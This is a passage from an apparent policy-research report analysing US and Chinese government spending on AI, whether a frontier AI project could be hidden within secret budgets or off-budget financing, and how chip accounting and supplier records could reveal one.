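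Defining AI spending differently changes the trend as well as the total. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market-research report from GovWin IQ, finds $5.6 billion in AI contract obligations over three years, or nearly $1.9 billion a year, and growth of 6 percent over the whole period. The first two Brookings counts found obligations of $261 million and $675 million, a rise of more than 150 percent. GovWin IQ probably counted many contracts whose descriptions do not mention AI. If so, some of the growth in the Brookings figures may come from officials and companies using the term "AI" more often.

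All these counts leave out classified contracts. A contract for general cloud computing may also pay for a lot of AI without mentioning it.

### Civilian research

Contract counts also understate spending on civilian research, because much of it goes to universities as grants. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, requested about $655 million for AI in fiscal 2026, more than the AI contracts of Commerce, Health and Human Services and NASA combined. The Energy Department also funds AI research at its national laboratories, on supercomputers that scientists use for many other things.

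Civilian agencies publish the recipient and amount of each grant, so a large AI project would be difficult to hide among them. Inconsistent definitions of AI research are a bigger problem than secrecy in these records. A biologist who uses a model to predict protein shapes may count as an AI researcher in one agency's total but not in another's. Even under a broad definition, American civilian spending on AI research would be far smaller than the Pentagon's request for computing.

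### The secret $9 billion request

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. The story, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, relied on current and former officials, who said the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centers that could hold the newest chips.

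The agencies run their classified models mainly on cloud networks that Amazon operates for them, physically separate from its commercial ones. The request was partly for infrastructure to support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and very large amounts of electricity. Without those chips, the CIA and the NSA could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT on their secret networks. The officials described a plan to run models that private companies had built, and nothing in the story suggests that the agencies wanted to build a frontier model themselves.

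Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. In the meantime, the administration was reprogramming $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for the cloud companies to build new classified data centers.

The published budget would have shown almost no sign of this. The request for the National Intelligence Program was $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027, the same as the year before. An extra $9 billion would have raised it by 11 percent. The White House may have approved the chips after setting that total, planned to pay for them over several years, or put some of the cost in the military intelligence request, which rose sharply. It could also have cut other programs to make room. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell which explanation was right, and would have had no reason to look for one. The $800 million would be even harder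 to find, because reprogramming moves money without changing the total.

The officials' account is detailed and fits Amazon's public announcement of a $50 billion program to upgrade its government cloud. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not offer a different figure. People who want the agencies to have more chips have a reason to publicize a shortage, which may have affected how urgent the problem sounded. But several officials seem unlikely to have invented a specific sum that Congress was about to examine.

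The public text of Congress's bills does not show what it did with the request. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates from May 20, about the time of the story. Its amounts are in the classified schedule, so the public text would be the same whether the committee approved, cut or refused the chips. The related defense authorization had not passed by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

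Later requests do not make this clear either. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mainly because of the war with Iran. Lackey points out that the request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" with no further detail. That amount could include some of the money for chips, but not all of it. The $46.0 billion for government-owned computing is large enough to include all of it. The Pentagon describes that sum as a joint investment with other agencies, so it might overlap with the spy agencies' request, and adding the two could count the same chips twice.

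The appropriated total for fiscal 2027 will probably not help much when the government publishes it, because a $9 billion increase could mean that Congress agreed to the request or that it paid for something else. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the fiscal 2025 total, it ruled out further disclosure of classified budget details, ExecutiveGov reports.

### The NSA's testing costs

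In September 2026 the Washington Sun reported that the NSA was spending billions of dollars that year to test AI models. This report also relied on people with access to the information.

The NSA's involvement in testing was already public. Defense One (2026) described a voluntary program under which companies would let the government examine their models before release. A June directive had also told intelligence and defense agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. But in August it was unclear whether the program was fully running or companies had begun supplying models. The program did not cover models whose weights anyone can download. Nothing in this public description suggested a cost in the billions.

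The NSA's last known budget request was $10.8 billion, for fiscal 2013. If the agency has kept the same share of the national intelligence budget, its request would now be about $17 billion. A bill of $2 billion, the least that "billions" can mean, would be about 12 percent of that. This comparison is rough, because the agency's share has probably changed since 2013.

"Testing" may also include spending on chips used for intelligence work. The chips that run a model during a test can run it for intelligence work afterwards, and an accountant could put their cost under either heading. Some of the NSA's testing money might therefore overlap with the $800 million that the administration reprogrammed for computing. The two news reports are better evidence that the spy agencies now spend billions on AI than of any exact total.

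### Chinese research budgets and military contracts

China's central government budgeted 398.1 billion yuan, about $55 billion, for science and technology in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before. The published budget does not list AI separately, so outsiders have to estimate its share.

The best-known attempt to estimate China's public spending on AI is *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They worked from published grants and program budgets and made assumptions where they had no figures. They estimated that the Chinese government spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, well below the tens of billions that some commentators had suggested. The military part was the least certain, at $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, a ninefold range.

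Procurement notices show military spending in more detail. China's armed forces publish some of their tenders and contract awards, as the Pentagon does. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment and systems. The notices leave out the most secret purchases, so the true figure was probably higher.

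CSET returned to these records in 2025 with *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by Cole McFaul and colleagues. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They looked mainly at who won the contracts, and found many universities and young private companies alongside the state-owned arms makers. They had about eight times as many notices as the earlier study, but the difference doesn't measure how much spending changed after 2020. The two studies covered different periods and chose their contracts differently, and a notice for a small software purchase counts the same as one for a fleet of drones.

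Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, with about 400 billion yuan, or $56 billion, coming from the government. The government portion is at least six times CSET's highest estimate for 2018. Spending had grown in those seven years, but the two figures also measure different things. The bank counted capital investment, such as data centers and chips, while CSET counted research. Comparing the bank's figure for China with the National Science Foundation's for the United States would make China look far ahead, but most of the gap would come from the difference in measures.

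### China's investment funds

The largest published sums are for state investment funds, which buy shares in companies. These funds are a form of off-budget spending, in which the state directs the money but much of it passes through funds, companies or loans outside the budget. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study by Kyle Chan and colleagues, describes the funds as part of a wider effort that also includes state-backed laboratories, computing centers and vouchers that cities give companies to pay for computing.

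| Fund | Announced | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Semiconductors |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | AI companies |
| National venture capital guidance fund | March 2025 | about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | AI and other new technologies |

None of these is a yearly budget. Officials hope the venture capital fund will attract its trillion yuan over 20 years, partly from local governments and private investors. Spread evenly, that would be about 50 billion yuan a year, shared among AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields. The chip fund has firmer commitments, but its investors pay over time. Six large state-owned banks promised about a third of its capital and told shareholders they expected to pay it within ten years.

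Some funds never raise what they announce. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), by Ngor Luong and colleagues at CSET, found that by early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent of the target. Local officials could win credit for announcing a large fund whether or not investors came forward, which gave them a reason to inflate targets.

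The money a fund raises may still go unspent for years, because its managers have to find companies to invest in and those companies may hold on to the cash. The fund also receives shares it can sell later, so the state may get back some or all of what it paid, whereas a research grant of the same size would cost it more.

Funds can also invest in one another. The third phase of the chip fund is a partner in the AI fund, so adding their announced sizes, 344 billion yuan and 60 billion yuan, counts some money twice. A provincial fund that invests alongside them may have borrowed its share from a state bank, and that loan could appear in a third total. The announced sizes therefore suggest which industries the government favors, but they are a poor measure of what it spent on AI in any given year.

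### What China has withdrawn

Chinese officials have noticed how much outsiders learn from published records. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American research groups, including CSET, had prompted Beijing to restrict foreign access to databases of company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic papers and statistical yearbooks. Starting in April 2023, CNKI, the main Chinese library of academic papers, cut off many foreign universities from its collections of dissertations, conference papers and yearbooks.

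Like the National Reconnaissance Office in 2017, Beijing reasons that individually harmless records can be sensitive when combined. But the restrictions have been uneven. CSET could still collect thousands of award notices from 2023 and 2024, because the Chinese military has to tell private companies what it is buying if it wants their bids.

Company registrations may be the more serious loss. They let an analyst trace a fund's money through its partners to the company that received it, and so remove the double counting. Without them, an analyst may have to rely on the fund's announced size, which is usually the largest and least accurate figure. Restricting the records could therefore lead foreigners to overestimate China's spending on AI, which the government may not mind if it wants to impress its rivals.

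## Would the cost of frontier AI fit inside a secret budget?

Whether frontier AI is too expensive to hide depends on which expense a state has to hide. A single training run, the long computation that produces a model, costs less than many secret aircraft programs did. A leading developer's yearly computing bill would take at least a quarter of the money requested for the National Intelligence Program (NIP). Each year, the four largest American investors in data centers together spend more than five times the whole American intelligence request.

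### Four prices

The leading American developers do not publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the amount of computing used. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put the largest run known by mid-2025, for xAI's model Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their price assumptions imply about $45,000 for an H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of computing power. If chips last four years and make up 80 percent of the total cost, an hour on one H100 costs about $1.60. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, the Grok 3 run would have taken about 280 million of those hours and cost about $450 million. Lower-precision arithmetic would double the speed and halve the cost.

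The best figures for a whole company come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and published its accounts in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Of that, $5.6 billion came in the second quarter, about two-thirds more than in the first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter, the company also paid for $5 billion of short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

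If Anthropic's spending stays at the second quarter's pace, its computing bill for 2026 will be about $20 billion. If the short-term purchases were additional to that spending and continue through December, it will be about $30 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone in the first half, which is more than the $8.945 billion for all computing in the company's accounts. The larger figure may include other research costs.

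Anthropic's accounts also allow a guess at what a newer training run costs. If the company had put half of its second-quarter computing into one run for 100 days, that run would have cost about $3 billion. Failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries would be extra.

The largest AI data centers draw around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions about prices and power, a one-gigawatt center full of H100s would cost about $40 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the American government, or about $38 billion a gigawatt.

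Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their full-year forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| One training run | $0.2–3 billion |
| Anthropic's computing bill for 2026 | $20–30 billion |
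| Building one data center of one gigawatt | $40–60 billion |
| Capital investment by four large companies in 2026 | $720–740 billion |

These costs overlap. Anthropic's bill includes rent on data centers that cloud companies have already built, and a training run uses only a few months of its chips' working lives. Adding the cost of a run to the cost of its data center would count the same chips twice.

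A secret project would avoid some of a company's costs because it would have no customers to serve. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of its computing bill. But a secret project would also have no revenue from customers, so the state would have to pay for everything itself. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion covered all but $567 million of its operating costs.

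### A Manhattan Project for AI

Berg and Ho asked how much computing power an American national project could gather by the end of 2027. They imagined that the government would start the project, pool private companies' chips, and invest the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's spending peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed plenty of political support and did not specify how secret the project would be.

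They made the estimate in two ways. Starting from money, they supposed that the government spent Apollo's budget of $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware, and that each dollar bought 30 percent more computing every year. The chips could then carry out a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, 300 times as large as Grok 3's. With the Manhattan Project's $122 billion, the run would be about 150 times as large.

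In their chip-based estimate, Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together, these chips would equal 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the results of their two calculations. Both assume spending close to the Apollo program's level, so the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project understates the cost by about half.

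The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 New York City uses on average, and that new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. The plants would cost only about $8 billion. But 27 million H100s running at full power, with their cooling, would draw about 38 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce that to about 18. The rest of the reduction appears to come from assuming that chips working at 40 percent of their top speed use 40 percent of their power, but busy chips usually draw much more than that.

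A budget of $122 billion would be about 1.5 times the NIP request and 92 percent of the combined requests for national and military intelligence. It would also be about 1.7 percent of federal spending, which is now about $7 trillion, whereas the Manhattan Project took 1 percent in its peak year. The two budgets are the same share of the economy, but federal spending was more than 40 percent of GDP during the war and is now less than a quarter.

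Private investment has also grown since Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025. Four companies together now invest about six times $122 billion a year. A government that spent $122 billion on one training effort could probably still outspend any single company's, but it would have to buy chips in a market where those companies are already the main customers.

### Three programs in the American budget

The table compares three hypothetical AI programs with three published sums. ODNI announced an NIP request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027, and the Department of War requested $50.0 billion for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). The last column uses the $19.8 billion rise in classified Air Force and Space Force funding, taken from a table in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

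| Yearly cost | Share of NIP request | Share of MIP request | Share of the rise in classified lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.2% | 2% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 12% | 20% | 51% |
| $100 billion | 122% | 200% | 505% |

A program that cost $1 billion a year would not be noticeable amid the normal yearly changes in any of these budgets. At Berg and Ho's prices, $1 billion would buy about 18,000 H100s, which would draw about 25 megawatts. The same money could instead rent enough chips for a training run as large as Grok 3's, with some left over. But Anthropic would spend more than 20 times as much in a year at its second-quarter rate.

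A program of $10 billion a year would be visible in the NIP if it arrived all at once. It would raise the total by 12 percent, a larger increase than in any year from fiscal 2005 to fiscal 2025. It would also exceed the unusually large increase in the fiscal 2026 request, which was $8.5 billion according to the Congressional Research Service. Analysts would see the jump but could not explain it. Paying for the program through an emergency spending bill would not hide the increase, because the appropriated figure that ODNI publishes each fall includes supplemental funding.

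The government could avoid that jump by building up the program slowly. Adding $3.3 billion a year for three years would raise the total by about 4 percent a year, which would look ordinary. The government could also save up. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recommends that Congress give a national AI project "no-year" money, which does not expire, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the project. Such a project could build up billions in unspent funds, as the National Reconnaissance Office did, and then spend them all on chips at once.

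The Pentagon's accounts already have room for a $10 billion program. The MIP request is $19.1 billion above the previous appropriation, and the Space Force's single classified research line would rise by $10.8 billion. Nothing public links either increase to AI, and new satellites or aircraft could easily account for both. But an outsider could not use the published figures to rule out a secret AI program of this size. The White House's secret $9 billion request for chips suggests officials consider such a sum manageable.

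A $100-billion-a-year program would be larger than the NIP, twice the size of the MIP, and larger than all the labeled classified lines for the Air Force and Space Force. Only the defense budget as a whole is large enough to contain it. According to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026), the defense request is $1.5 trillion, up $445 billion, or 42 percent. A $100 billion program would take up 22 percent of that increase.

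One Pentagon account would grow by almost that much. In the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, research funding for defense-wide agencies rises from $58.6 billion in fiscal 2026 to $156.2 billion in fiscal 2027. But $100.5 billion of the request depends on the reconciliation bill, which may not pass, and much of it is for drones and other programs that the Pentagon has promoted openly. If officials put a secret program of this size under a false title, they would have to defend that title to hundreds of legislators who had other uses for the money. They could split the program into a thousand lines of $100 million each, but then hundreds of managers would have to answer for money they did not control. Officials could not keep the cost of such a program secret, though they might hide its purpose for a while.

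These comparisons cover a single year, but a program that tried to keep up with the leading companies would have to grow. A $1 billion program growing by 84 percent a year, as the four companies' investment did, would pass $10 billion within four years.

### The same programs in China

Outsiders know much less about the Chinese budget, so these comparisons are rough. The US Defense Department's estimate of Chinese military spending in 2024 implies an announced budget of about $236 billion. At the usual growth of about 7 percent, that budget gains roughly $17 billion a year. A $1 billion program would not be noticeable in it. A $10 billion program would take more than half of one year's increase, but the published total would still look normal because China publishes so little about what it contains. A $100 billion program would take more than 40 percent of the announced budget, and Beijing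 could not fit it in without giving up a large part of its armed forces.

Frontier AI spending would be harder to hide in the central government's science budget, which was about $55 billion in 2025, after growing by about $5 billion. Adding a new $10 billion program to the normal increase would triple it, and a $100 billion program would be nearly twice the whole budget.

Much of China's military spending is outside its announced budget, which gives the government more room to hide a program. The U.S. Defense Department estimates that China's total military spending in 2024 was between about $330 billion and $450 billion. Because that range is $120 billion wide, an American analyst could not rule out a secret $100 billion AI program from the totals alone. But the width of the range reflects the analyst's limited knowledge and doesn't make spending at the high end more likely. China would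 also still have to find the money.

Harris and Harris write that China has announced AI infrastructure investments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for China's lower prices. At the market exchange rate, the total would be roughly half that, which is probably the better figure because chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center and are not much cheaper in China. Both figures are totals for announced investment, not yearly budgets.

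### Renting from Amazon

A state can use a data center without building one. American spy agencies already run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's networks. Amazon is paying for the $50 billion expansion of its government cloud, announced in 2025, without a government appropriation. The agencies pay fees as they use the service.

Such spending is easier to hide in Amazon's accounts than in the intelligence budget. If Amazon spread the $50 billion over five years, it would spend $10 billion a year, which is 12 percent of the NIP request but less than 5 percent of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon expects to invest in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same forecast. Fitzgerald's figures show that Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion between January and July. An investor could not tell from those totals how much of the increase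 was for the government.

Outsiders know about the $50 billion because Amazon chose to announce it, and a company that wants more government business has good reason to advertise. If the government asked for silence, American securities law would allow the head of a national security agency, with the president's authority, to excuse the company in writing from some of the usual accounting rules. The agency must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a yearly summary of such orders, so a few legislators would still find out. Amazon's senior managers, the engineers with clearances, the chip supplier and the agencies that use the service would also know.

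Private financing only delays the cost to the public. If the equipment lasts five years, Amazon has to recover about $10 billion a year in fees before it pays for electricity and staff or makes a profit. Those fees would be spread across many agencies and several years, which makes them harder to recognize than a $50 billion construction project, though Congress still has to approve the money.

Discounts can remove some of the cost. In June 2026 Amazon offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits toward cloud services, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). An agency that used all the credits would receive $1 billion of computing at list prices, as much as the smallest program in the table, without that amount appearing in its budget.

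A government can also pay for computing with land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centers that private companies would finance. A state could accept computing time as rent for sites like these, and its budget would show neither the land's value nor the computing, though the developers and their lenders would know the terms.

Ordinary commercial data centers are less useful for secret work than their number suggests. Officials told the New York Times, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that companies cannot quickly convert commercial centers for classified use, which requires stricter security. An agency could instead rent ordinary capacity through a front company, and the cloud company might not know who its customer really was. Anthropic obtained $5 billion of short-term computing in one quarter, and a front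 company spending $1 billion a year would need only a twentieth as much each quarter. But foreign spies, who are usually the people the state most wants to keep the work from, would find it easier to break into an ordinary data center.

### Promises, loans and shares

A state can promise to buy a service years before it pays anything. Suppose a company needs $20 billion to build a data center, and the government promises to rent it for $5 billion a year once it opens. The company can use that promise to borrow the money from a bank, and the government spends nothing during the two or three years of construction. Anthropic finances its computing in a similar way. Forlini reports that, starting around September 2026, it signed leases worth $125.2 billion over five years for data centers that its partners will set up and manage. That turns the construction cost into payments of about $25 billion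 a year.

American law makes secret promises of this kind difficult. Officials generally may not commit the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so a long contract usually lets the government withdraw if Congress does not provide the money. A bank would lend less against such a contract, or charge more. Countries without such a rule have more freedom to make these promises. In either case, the bank would want to read the contract, and the company's directors and auditors would see it too. A publicly traded company normally reports the total value of its signed future business, and a large rise in that total with no named customer would attract questions.

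The budget can show much less than the government lends. Since 1990, American budget rules have recorded most federal loans at their expected cost to taxpayers, after repayments and interest. If the government lends $10 billion to a data center company and expects to lose 5 percent, the budget shows a cost of $500 million, even though the company can buy $10 billion worth of chips. The lending agency, the White House budget office and the company's other creditors would know the full amount. The creditors care because they need to know who gets paid first if the company fails.

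A state can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the American government became one of Intel's largest owners by buying about 10 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. It needed no new appropriation because it used money that Congress had already provided for grants to Intel, including $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. The deal became public because Intel's shares trade publicly. If a government bought into a private company, the other investors, the board and the lawyers would know, but they could all sign confidentiality agreements.

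### State companies and sovereign funds

A government can hide spending more simply through companies it owns. If it owns a telephone company, it can tell the company to build a data center for the army. The company records the cost as ordinary investment, and the government pays later by receiving smaller dividends. China's three main telephone companies are state-owned and operate large data centers. They also have outside shareholders, so they publish their total investment, where a careful reader might notice a sudden rise. A state arms maker without outside shareholders can publish much less, though its managers, the ministry that supervises it and the state banks that lend to it would still know about the spending.

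A state power company can hide part of the cost by selling a data center discounted electricity. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour would be worth about $175 million a year. No budget would list that amount as AI spending. The power company's accountants would notice the loss, and its other customers might too if their prices rose to cover it.

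Sovereign funds, which invest a state's savings, are best suited to secrecy because many of them answer to a ruler or a small council. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, was among the first investors in Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. A fund with $300 billion that moved 3 percent of its money into AI every year would invest $9 billion a year, and none of it would appear in a defense, intelligence or science budget. The fund's managers and the companies receiving the money would know, but few outsiders would have to be told unless the fund invested abroad, where regulators who review such deals might find out.

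Abu Dhabi or China could use these routes more easily than the United States, because neither has an elected legislature that can refuse the money or an opposition that gains by exposing the spending. The United States has more private capital to draw on, but the people who control it want contracts, which create records and involve lawyers.

### Too expensive to hide?

Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists about a possible American project, doubt that the government could pay for all of it. They think a secure project would cost even more than the $300 billion that the large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, which was almost 20 percent of what Congress votes each year outside programs such as Social Security. At the 2026 level of investment, the share would be well over 40 percent. Harris and Harris also think the project would need both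 Congress's support and private investors who could expect a return. Their argument, though not mainly about budget secrecy, counts against hiding the project, because thousands of investors could not keep it secret and Congress could not approve such a sum through a handful of cleared members.

They also report that several teams have studied whether an existing data center could be made secure enough for such a project, and have tentatively concluded that it could not. If that is right, a state that wanted protection against the best foreign spies could not save money by moving into commercial buildings and would have to build its own. Harris and Harris favor a large, well-guarded national effort, so they have some reason to stress how inadequate existing buildings are. But the officials who spoke to the New York Times described the same difficulty with classified work in general.

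The comparison with total investment exaggerates what a secret project would need. Cloud companies spread their computing across many customers and products, while a secret state project might have a few thousand users. Berg and Ho calculate that combining existing American AI computing under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had, without any new purchases. A government could also use emergency powers to put its own orders first. That would cost far less than building new capacity, but the companies whose orders were delayed would know the reason.

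A capable model can cost far less to train than the largest ones do. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so a state might not be able to build a competitive model for that amount. A state can save still more by downloading a publicly available model and adapting it to secret work.

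The cheapest way to get a frontier model is to use one that somebody else has paid to develop. In May 2026 the National Security Agency was already using Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced model, even though the Pentagon had called the company a threat to its supply chain. Anthropic's investors and customers had paid for the model's development. Officials said that the model worked on an older generation of chips and that the two sides were completing a classified contract. The agency had to accept some conditions, including a ban on using the model on Americans' data, so the company knew about the arrangement and had some control over it.

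A foreign state might steal a model instead. Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but they rely heavily on unnamed insiders, and a penetrated company has not necessarily lost its best model. A successful thief would avoid the whole cost of training and pay only for the chips to run the model. A few hundred million dollars a year could pay for a useful number of chips, and even the smallest budget discussed here could hide that sum.

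Much of the disagreement arises because people use "frontier AI project" to mean different things. A state that wants to develop its own models at Anthropic's pace would need $20 billion to $30 billion a year now, and more each year after that. The Pentagon's classified accounts might absorb this for a year or two, but the increase would soon become too large to pass for spending on satellites and aircraft. A state willing to adapt or steal other people's models can do a great deal with $1 billion, an amount no analyst would find in a published total. But it would depend on the companies that build the leading models, and would fall behind if they stopped selling to it or got better at preventing theft.

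## What would reveal an AI project whose funding was hidden?

A state that hides the funding of an AI project still has to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and skilled workers. Its suppliers keep their own accounts, and some publish part of them. An investigator who finds nothing in the budget can start with the suppliers, as Wall Street analysts did in the 1980s when they searched Lockheed's finances for signs of secret aircraft.

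### What suppliers and workers know

A handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and even fewer factories make them. Nvidia, the largest designer, reports its sales every quarter and must disclose when one customer accounts for 10 percent or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. In late 2025 its data center sales passed $50 billion in one quarter. A secret $1 billion order would have been about 2 percent of that, and nobody could have picked it out of the total.

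The people who handle an order know much more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. It was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities also secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

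Builders and power companies keep their own records. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings. The local power company has to know how much electricity the site will draw before connecting it. A military base or a foreign government may withhold these records, but the engineers who prepared them still know what is in them.

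The researchers may be the hardest part of an AI project to hide, because there are so few of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people worldwide do work relevant to frontier AI. Colleagues may notice when well-known researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb.

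### Reconciling chips sold with chips found

Analysts can look for missing chips by comparing the number a company sold with the number they can locate. In an invented example, a chip maker reports $40 billion in sales for the year, and analysts think its chips sell for $40,000 on average.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold ($40 billion ÷ $40,000) | 1,000,000 |
| Located in known data centers | 850,000 |
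| In warehouses or awaiting installation | 60,000 |
| Broken or retired | 20,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **70,000** |

Seventy thousand missing chips would be enough for a serious secret project, but that figure depends on the analysts' guess at the average price. If the price was $43,000, the company sold about 930,000 chips and none are missing. The count of located chips is also uncertain, and a 10 percent error in it would be 85,000 chips, which is more than the gap. The residual method has the same weakness when analysts apply it to budgets.

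Checking one customer at a time works better because it doesn't depend on the average price. Suppose the chip maker delivered 50,000 chips to one cloud company, and inspectors who read the serial numbers find only 30,000 in its buildings. The company then has to explain where the other 20,000 went.

According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The reports suggest that the other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't show where they are.

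Chip accounting also reveals little about what the chips are used for. If Amazon buys 100,000 chips and rents them to a spy agency, an analyst will find them in Amazon's buildings and mark them as accounted for. The method is better suited to finding chips that a country could not buy openly than chips it makes itself. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has no public shareholders and does not publish its chip output, so an analyst would have to guess the output figure in the first line of the table.

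### The chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have brought some in anyway, and prosecutors, reporters and researchers have all tried to measure this hidden stock, which makes it a good test of chip accounting.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (A newer chip can count as several H100s.) The median is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

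The direct evidence comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases supply 89 percent of it. One is Megaspeed, and the other concerns the American server maker Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of one of Supermicro's founders, on charges that he masterminded a scheme to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro itself. According to the indictment, the company that ordered the servers had no room to store or use so many. Investigators could likewise compare any suspicious buyer's orders with the space it has for them.

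To estimate a total from the documented cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the smuggling has come to light. It assumed a share between 10 and 80 percent, most likely about 25 percent, partly because investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. If all 282,000 documented chips reached China, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's median from this method is 530,000, lower than a 25 percent rate would suggest, because it discounts unproven allegations and allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

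A second count starts from the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, and Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each. The median was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two counts agree fairly well, which is some reassurance, but they are not fully independent. They share several cases, and some of the servers that reporters saw for sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Averaging the two counts made the final range narrower than either count's range, but because of this overlap the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range.

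Estimates of the hidden stock of AI chips have improved as more cases have come out. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, covered only 2024, and its upper figure was about 45 times its lower one. Epoch AI's range for the same year is narrower, with an upper figure about seven times the lower one.

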